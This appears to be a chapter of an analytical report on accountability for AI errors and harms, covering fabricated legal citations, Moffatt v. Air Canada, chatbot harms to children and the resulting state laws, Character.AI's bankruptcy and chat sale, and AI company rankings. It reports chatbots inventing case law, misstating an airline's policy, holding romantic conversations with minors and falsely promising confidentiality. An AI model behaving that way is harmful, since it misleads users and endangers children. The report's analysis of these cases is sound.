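The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The latest comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), which also reports that new cases have begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

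Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, but it listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. He probably added about a quarter of the older cases later, so the recent quarters may be similarly incomplete. But lawyers also use AI more now, so the error rate per filing may have fallen faster than the number of cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

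The database also omits errors that nobody noticed. Hicks describes new research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily for a client, or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. Those decisions are real, so a program that checks only whether a case exists will not flag them.

### Who paid for the invented cases

Courts have penalized the people who filed documents containing AI errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a local colleague who had received the brief at the last minute. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered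 them.

A judge has authority over whoever signs a filing, but the company that built the chatbot is usually not part of the case. Lawyers have begun to name the products they used, according to Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase*, but this does not necessarily help them. One lawyer told a court that he had relied on a promise of accurate citations from the legal publisher LexisNexis, and he still had to pay $3,500.

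Many of those responsible are not lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026, about 60% of them from people representing themselves. These litigants may lose their case or have to pay the other side's costs. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that free and cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many people who cannot afford a lawyer.

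Some courts have responded with rules for users. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule can be enforced against the filer, but it doesn't change the chatbot.

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, did fix a related fault. When Judge Castel attached one of the invented cases to his ruling as an example, both databases copied its full text into their collections, with links to other fake cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with a picture and added disclaimers. They now put a notice on any decision that discusses invented citations and try to stop those citations from linking to anything.

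### Testing tools that promised accuracy

Legal publishers offered what looked like a technical solution to invented citations. Their research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then draw on real cases as well as what it learned in training. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the method reduced errors to nearly zero.

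In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with more than 200 legal questions, using a method they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4.

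Even at a hallucination rate of 17%, a lawyer who asked ten such questions had roughly a five in six chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer. The rate in ordinary use may have been lower, because the researchers chose some questions to expose weaknesses.

The first version of the Stanford study, published in May 2024, left out the Westlaw research tool. Critics complained about the study's method and fairness, and Stanford agreed to extend it, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The researchers said they had asked for the Westlaw tool several times and Thomson Reuters had refused (Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). When they later tested it, it hallucinated more than the other two tools. Thomson Reuters put the tool's accuracy at about 90%, according to Artificial Lawyer's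 *Thomson Reuters* (2024). The two sides may have used very different questions, but only the Stanford team had published a test that others could examine.

The suppliers then changed their marketing. Charlotin compared old and new versions of their websites in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. In one post, LexisNexis now promises "Trustworthy" citations instead of "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", and several companies have adopted the slogan "trust but verify". The new wording is more honest, but the suppliers are also telling customers to do the checking.

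Charlotin thinks the products have improved too, and he calls the Stanford figures outdated. The figures probably no longer describe what lawyers can buy, but a re-test of the same products on similar questions would be better evidence than his impression. The newer tests measure something else. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that is itself no longer current, hallucinated legal citations at a rate of 6.57%, significantly worse than some earlier models. The research on weak arguments and overturned cases that Hicks describes comes from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms.

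### An airline answers for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

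Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

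Air Canada's liability was for negligence, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless. British food sellers after 1875 could be liable without proof of carelessness. In practice, the tribunal required little proof from Moffatt. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Moffatt also did not have to find out who had built the chatbot.

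The *Moffatt* decision has limited authority. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis. California has since addressed the same defence by statute. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

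The sum was also tiny for an airline. If a chatbot misled 100 customers in the same way and two of them brought a claim, the airline would pay those two about C$1,600 in total and keep roughly C$64,000 from the other 98. Moffatt wrote to Air Canada for months and then argued the case without a lawyer, which most people would not do for C$650.

Business Law Today advised companies, among other things, to train their systems to be accurate and to warn consumers of any limitations. A warning costs much less than making a chatbot accurate. It might also help in court, because a company could argue that a customer who had seen the warning was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer.

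### Experiments with warnings

Experiments suggest that general warnings offer little protection. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated the influence of disclaimers on AI-generated information at 3.24 on average, almost the same as for material on finance (3.27) and medicine (3.23). The AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce their trust in the AI or their belief that it was correct. Some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. Others seem to have stopped noticing warnings that always appeared at the top of the page. These are mostly reports of what people thought, so they are weaker evidence of what people would do with a wrong answer.

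Information about a particular answer seems to work better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI system. The researchers varied whether its answers, some of them wrong, came with explanations or sources.

| Added to the answer | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
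|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less | Fell |

Self-contradictory explanations also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions. In it, answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the system less and get more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

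This counts against the Wisconsin warnings, which repeat the same text for every defendant and don't indicate which scores are wrong. Judges may read more carefully than the people in these experiments, but they also see the same warnings repeatedly. The finding about sources is also hard to apply to legal research, because an invented citation looks like a real source until the reader tries to open it.

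### Should the professional check everything?

Courts have good reason to make lawyers check their briefs. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, and clients pay partly for that assurance. Unlike the AI's developer, she also knows the case. Checking works whatever tool she used, and for a colleague's mistakes as well as AI's. It need not be expensive, since the Free Law Project, the charity that published Hicks's guide, offers a free service that looks up citations in a collection of more than 18 million.

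One objection to having users check every output is that checking removes the tool's benefit and leaves the defect in place. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of error. Suppose an AI tool saves a lawyer four hours on a brief that cites 20 cases. Confirming that each case exists takes a minute, or 20 minutes in all, so she keeps most of the saving. Reading each case to see whether it supports her argument takes 15 minutes, or five hours in all, so she loses an hour overall. A careful lawyer would have read the cases anyway, so the five hours are not really due to the AI, but then the tool has saved her much less than its supplier promised.

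The burden of checking citations may also grow. Princeton CITP found that newer models put more citations in each document and draw on less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify. When a lawyer skips the checks, her opponent and the court's staff have to do them. Every other customer of the same tool has to repeat the checks too, although the developer could correct a common fault once for everyone.

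Lawyers should check what they sign, but that duty is a poor reason to excuse the supplier. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told Law360, which LexisNexis owns, that law firms should use their purchasing power to make suppliers test their products publicly. Large firms could probably do this, but the lawyers in *Mata* could not have put much pressure on suppliers. They said they had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases.

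## Chatbots and children: from press reports to statutes

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Less than a year later, California passed a law on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship with the user.

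Researchers found the faults in facial analysis software and Epic's sepsis model by testing the systems on thousands of cases. The evidence about chatbots and children came mostly from families who read their children's conversations and from an internal company document that Reuters obtained. A conversation can show what a chatbot told one child, but not how often chatbots behave that way.

### What came before each change

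| Date | Change | What immediately preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds referrals to a suicide helpline | Garcia's lawsuit, the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | A lawsuit by two Texas families |
| August 2025 | Meta deletes passages from its chatbot rules | Questions from Reuters |
| Late August 2025 | Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers | The Reuters report and a letter from 44 attorneys general |
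| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | A lawsuit over a teenager's death and a letter from two attorneys general |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Lawsuits, regulators' questions, California's new law and a Senate bill |

Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A reporter's questions were therefore enough to change the written rules before the public knew about them. Meta had approved the behaviour in writing, so this flaw was closer to a grocer deliberately adding chicory to coffee than most AI errors are.

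State attorneys general cited the Meta document in a letter to AI companies later that month. According to BABL AI's *California AG to AI Industry*, they objected that Meta's rules let chatbots flirt with children as young as eight. By the end of August, Meta had said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them.

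On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to suicide. A week later the company promised parental controls, which it launched at the end of September. In the meantime, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had met OpenAI and written to its board. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, their letter said that OpenAI's restructuring plan was subject to review, which gave them unusual leverage. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thought the company was working quickly.

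The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, also ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to supply information about their chatbots' effects on children. The inquiry began on 11 September, after OpenAI had promised its controls, so it can't have prompted that promise.

Character.AI made the most drastic change. On 29 October 2025 it said that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit as the date approached. Fortune (2025) reports that the company gave regulators' questions as one reason. California's governor had signed the companion chatbot law 16 days earlier, and senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in the week of the announcement. Character.AI went further than the Californian law, which did not require a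 ban. Garcia did not believe that the company had acted "just because they're good corporate citizens", according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*.

### Did the chatbots behave differently?

The companies' announcements are much better documented than what their chatbots did afterwards. No published test appears to have used the same method to compare Character.AI's replies to minors before and after the ban, and comparable figures for Meta's and OpenAI's changes also seem to be missing.

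Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the chatbot as promising that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The company could not keep that promise, since it stored the conversations and later put them up for sale. But one quotation does not show how many of the company's characters made such promises, or whether the company later stopped them.

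The effect of an age limit also depends on whether the company knows which users are children. Garcia called Character.AI's plan for checking ages "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

A re-test would have to separate a fall in the number of children using a chatbot from a change in how safely it replies to them. Suppose 100 children use a chatbot and 30 receive a harmful reply. The company then bans minors, but 40 of the children claim to be adults and the age check catches only half of those. The 20 who remain receive harmful replies at the same rate as before, so six children do. The ban has reduced harm by 80%, a real achievement, but the chatbot is no safer for the children who can still reach it. A tester who used only accounts with honest birth dates would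 find no harmful replies.

### What the first statutes require

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Washington's will follow in January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's in July 2027.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that all of these laws require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for recognising users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to a helpline. Five states, including New York, require a reminder every three hours for all users. California requires reminders every three hours only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require them every hour for minors.

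SB 243 also requires companies to try to keep sexually explicit content away from minors. But its special protections for minors apply only when a company knows that the user is a minor, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). A company that never checks ages can say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not know. Britain's 1860 food law had a similar weakness, because its health offence covered only sellers who knew that the food was harmful.

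The two laws also give different people the power to enforce them. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. In California an injured user can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, so a family there does not have to wait for an official to act. The legal fees may matter more than the $1,000, since few lawyers would take a case for a share of that. Jake Moffatt, for example, had to argue his C$650 claim against Air Canada without a lawyer.

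JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* describes California's duties as procedural, meaning that a company must set up the required safeguards and document them. The law does not say how many users in crisis the safeguards must detect. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the information. A high number could mean that a chatbot detects crises well, or that many of its users are in crisis. The office could tell these apart only if it also knew how many users in crisis the chatbot missed.

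California passed further laws on 10 September 2026, with Adam Raine's mother at the event. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that they include limits on chatbot sessions. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that they also include penalties for technology companies that harm children.

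No court appears to have awarded damages under SB 243. Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, filing against Character.AI on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It had no companion chatbot law to sue under. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* suggests that other states could adapt Kentucky's arguments under their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

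### Objections to the lawsuits and the laws

Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output and its users' right to receive it. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app's design was defective. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

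The free-speech objection is stronger against rules prohibiting romantic or emotionally manipulative conversation than against a required notice that the user is talking to a machine. The notice adds information without suppressing any speech, while the rules restrict what a chatbot may say, and manipulation is hard to distinguish from sympathy. Legislators can answer that they have long restricted what companies may offer to children, but this answer is weaker if the rules also limit adults.

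Another objection is that strict rules would cut teenagers off from something useful. In 2025 California's legislature passed a tougher bill, AB 1064, which would have required companies from 2027 to reasonably determine that a user was not a child before providing a companion chatbot (Kelley Drye, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, warning that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. Character.AI announced its own ban about two weeks later. That weakens the argument that companies could not operate under such a rule, though it does not show whether teenagers are better off without the chatbots.

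Age checks also require adults to prove their age, often by handing over more personal information. MultiState reports that some states avoid this by giving every user the same protection. Adults then face restrictions meant for children.

Companies also complain about broad definitions and conflicting state rules. The privacy professionals' association IAPP points out that many definitions of a companion chatbot could cover general services such as ChatGPT. But people also use those services as companions, and the Raine case was about ChatGPT. Most of the laws exempt customer service tools and business software.

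In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed a federal bill that would have overridden state chatbot laws, although a single national law would solve the problem of conflicting rules. In *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office called the bill's standards ineffective and argued that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

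Companies dispute that their chatbots caused the deaths. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no one can tell from a conversation log what would have happened without the chatbot. But if OpenAI's figure is right, referrals, which most of the new laws require, may achieve little when the conversation continues afterwards.

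### Why the laws came so quickly

Britain passed its 1860 Act nine years after *The Lancet*'s first reports, and Washington State passed its face recognition law two years after the Gender Shades audit. California passed its chatbot law less than 12 months after Garcia's lawsuit.

Parents describing what had happened to their own children helped to pass these laws. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to Congress, and few legislators would want to argue with them. The deaths in Bradford in 1858 had also helped to pass a law. Yet identifiable victims and children do not guarantee quick or effective action. New York's swill milk was notorious for killing infants, and the city's officials still cleared the dairies of wrongdoing.

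The chatbot cases had other advantages. Existing law let families and states sue without waiting for a new statute, and experienced lawyers were ready to help. The firm representing Kentucky had already played a leading role in lawsuits over opioids and social media addiction. The issue also did not divide the parties. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Republican-leaning Idaho and Nebraska alongside Democratic-leaning Oregon and Washington among the states with new laws.

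The first laws were also cheap to obey. A reminder every three hours costs a company almost nothing, whereas AB 1064 might have made it lose all its young users, and Newsom signed only the reminder law. Parliament had likewise passed its 1860 food law only after weakening it several times. California legislators waited only 11 months before passing a stricter law in 2026, which suggests that a mild first law does not always prevent a stricter one.

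### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The figures in the chief executive's declaration to the court, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), make the operational problems look much larger than the legal and regulatory ones.

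| Monthly amount | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January–August 2026 (average) | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 (average) | 2.5 |
| Revenue in the best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8–9 |

Character.ai's revenue in its best month would not have covered its computing costs in any of these periods. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The company had also lost its founders to Google in 2024, two months before Garcia sued.

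The ban on minors probably did not make much difference either. About a tenth of the company's US accounts were registered to minors. If those accounts brought in a tenth of the company's revenue in its best month, the ban cost about $0.5 million a month. The true figure could be higher, because some minors had registered as adults and others may have used the service more than adults did. But it would have to be many times higher to explain the losses.

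Exposure could still have mattered indirectly. Koebler argues that other AI companies with high costs have survived by raising more money or using advertising profits. Lawsuits over children's deaths may have made investors less willing to rescue Character.AI. The lawsuits did not create the gap between the company's costs and its revenue, but they may have hastened its failure. It is impossible to say whether the company would have survived without them, unless we know which investors refused and why.

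### The auction of users' chats

Character.AI's most valuable assets included its users' conversations. On 14 October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that they set nine conditions and that the draft sale contract included none of them.

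In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, agreed to pay $10 million for the platform unless somebody outbid it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed contract required a court order transferring the chats to the buyer without users' further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations. London's dairy companies once escaped their fines by dissolving. Here the product would continue under a new owner, while any remaining claims over past harm stayed with the bankrupt company.

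Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November to the planned auction of Character.AI users' chats. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) says that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI's privacy policy had said that it did not sell personal information for money, and the buyer would not have to delete a user's data on request. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the states also argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards in their companion chatbot laws. So within a year, states had used these laws to challenge a sale.

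The states won some concessions. At their urging, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the effect on users' privacy. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the buyer's financial backer, which the company had wanted to keep secret, was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bought a licence to some of the technology for another $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer. It said it was transferring the chats so that existing users could keep their accounts,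 and that the buyer would not receive the accounts of under-18 users or the data associated with them.

That exclusion meets one of the states' main demands, but it doesn't cover everyone they wanted to protect. The states had asked the court to exclude chats that users wrote as minors. Under the announced terms, the buyer could still receive the chat history of a 19-year-old who told a chatbot about self-harm at 16, because that user no longer has an under-18 account. It could also receive the chat history of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

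## Published rankings of AI companies and models

A company can sometimes wait out a single exposure, because lawsuits settle and reporters move on. A regularly published ranking is harder to ignore, because the company knows readers will see its next score beside its rivals' scores.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities rank AI developers by how much they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades their safety practices. A company can score badly in either ranking without selling a faulty product, so a bad score is not quite the same as public exposure of a product's flaws. But both rankings have appeared several times, so they offer some evidence of whether repeated publication keeps pressure on companies.

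### One hundred points for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build chatbots and other products. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's researchers, hoped that comparing companies with their competitors would motivate them to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

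The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses, such as the size of the training data, the names of outsiders who tested the model for risks, and the policy on protecting whistleblowers. In 2023 the researchers searched public documents for this information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they kept the same items but asked companies to submit reports.

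*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Only six companies appeared in all three editions.

| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
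| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Mistral, first scored in 2024, fell from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score any company has achieved.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the 2025 results. The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates a real decline because the mix of companies changed. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, and the four newcomers averaged less than 22. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49.

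The test also became harder. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were unchanged. In earlier years a company could earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points.

Some companies disclosed less, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on its Llama 2 model but not on Llama 4. Mistral's case is a little different, because anyone could download its leading model in 2024 but not its leading model in 2025.

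Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This affects the scores, because the researchers had no access to unpublished information from companies that did not take part. In 2025 they compiled the entries for Anthropic and Mistral themselves.

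The best evidence that the index changed anything comes from its second edition, in 2024, when each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 items. Companies again added or corrected information when they saw their draft scores in 2025, and the average score rose by almost ten points before publication. So researchers who are about to publish a ranking can get companies to disclose more by asking. But much of this information came out in reports that the companies wrote for the index, and when fewer companies wrote them, the public learned less.

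No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The third edition came out on 9 December 2025, so the next may not be ready yet.

### Staying off the bottom

Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five finished near the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low position but gain little from a high one. If this is right, repeated scoring will raise companies only to the level of their competitors. It may even allow them to disclose less, since a company that does so keeps its rank if its rivals do the same.

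The explanation fits Google and Amazon better than Meta, whose score fell by 29 points to put it ninth out of 13. It does not fit Elon Musk's xAI at all, since xAI tied for last place with the image generator Midjourney, on 14 points.

The risks of disclosure probably also discourage companies from answering. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training models on their work, so a company that describes its training data may help people sue it. Companies also treat their computing resources as a commercial secret. But IBM earned every available point on data and computing, so these disclosures are possible, at least for a company with a smaller model and customers who want them.

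IBM and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mostly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues point out that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. Such a business has reason to ask about training data and test results, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. Consumers have much less use for this information. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. The sample is small, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, but the pattern suggests that a ranking works best when customers would have asked the same questions anyway.

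### Four safety report cards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes the index's aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A panel of six to eight outside experts reviews evidence collected by the institute and gives each company letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averages these into a score on the US grade-point scale, where A is 4 and F is 0.

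It has published four editions, beginning with Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Overall score | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
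| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the six companies included in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.74 over the first year, then fell to 1.63. No company has yet earned an overall B.

Small changes in this table mean very little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in July 2026, but its score fell by just 0.03. Two experts had left the panel since December and one had joined. If one member of a panel of seven marks a company a whole grade lower than their predecessor did, the average falls by 0.14, more than the drop for any of the top three companies. The experts also decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The December 2024 scores are the hardest to compare, because the institute used 42 indicators then and reduced them to 33 in the next edition.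 The latest two editions are easier to compare, since 35 of the 37 indicators in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also appeared in the previous edition.

A clearer test is whether companies followed the institute's recommendations. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) recommended that xAI improve its draft safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. By December, according to the institute, xAI had published a final version. The institute had also told Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by December Anthropic had shared more details and promised to release the policy soon. But when the institute asked Zhipu to publish a safety framework the company had promised at a summit in Seoul, it did not. A year later the company, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework.

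OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025. The Future of Life Institute says it did so only after the press revealed restrictive clauses that stopped staff from criticising the company. Exposing a specific and embarrassing fact may have been more effective than giving the company a low grade.

A company's score can depend closely on whether it answers the institute's survey. Meta did not answer for the December 2025 edition, but it answered for the next one and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies' scores also changed for other reasons. For example, Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and the experts found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But answering the survey is one of the indicators, and a company that does not answer leaves the panel with less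 evidence in its favour.

Whether Meta appears to have improved also depends on the ranking. Its transparency score roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, while its safety score went up.

The four companies with the best grades in July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now say that whether they pause would depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. A company that expects to lose business by pausing evidently does not think a slightly better grade would make up for the loss.

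The companies might have retreated further without the index, but we cannot tell, because the institute grades nearly all the leading developers, leaving no similar ungraded company for comparison. The institute also relies mainly on what companies publish about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

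### Models that guess, and wrong answers for voters

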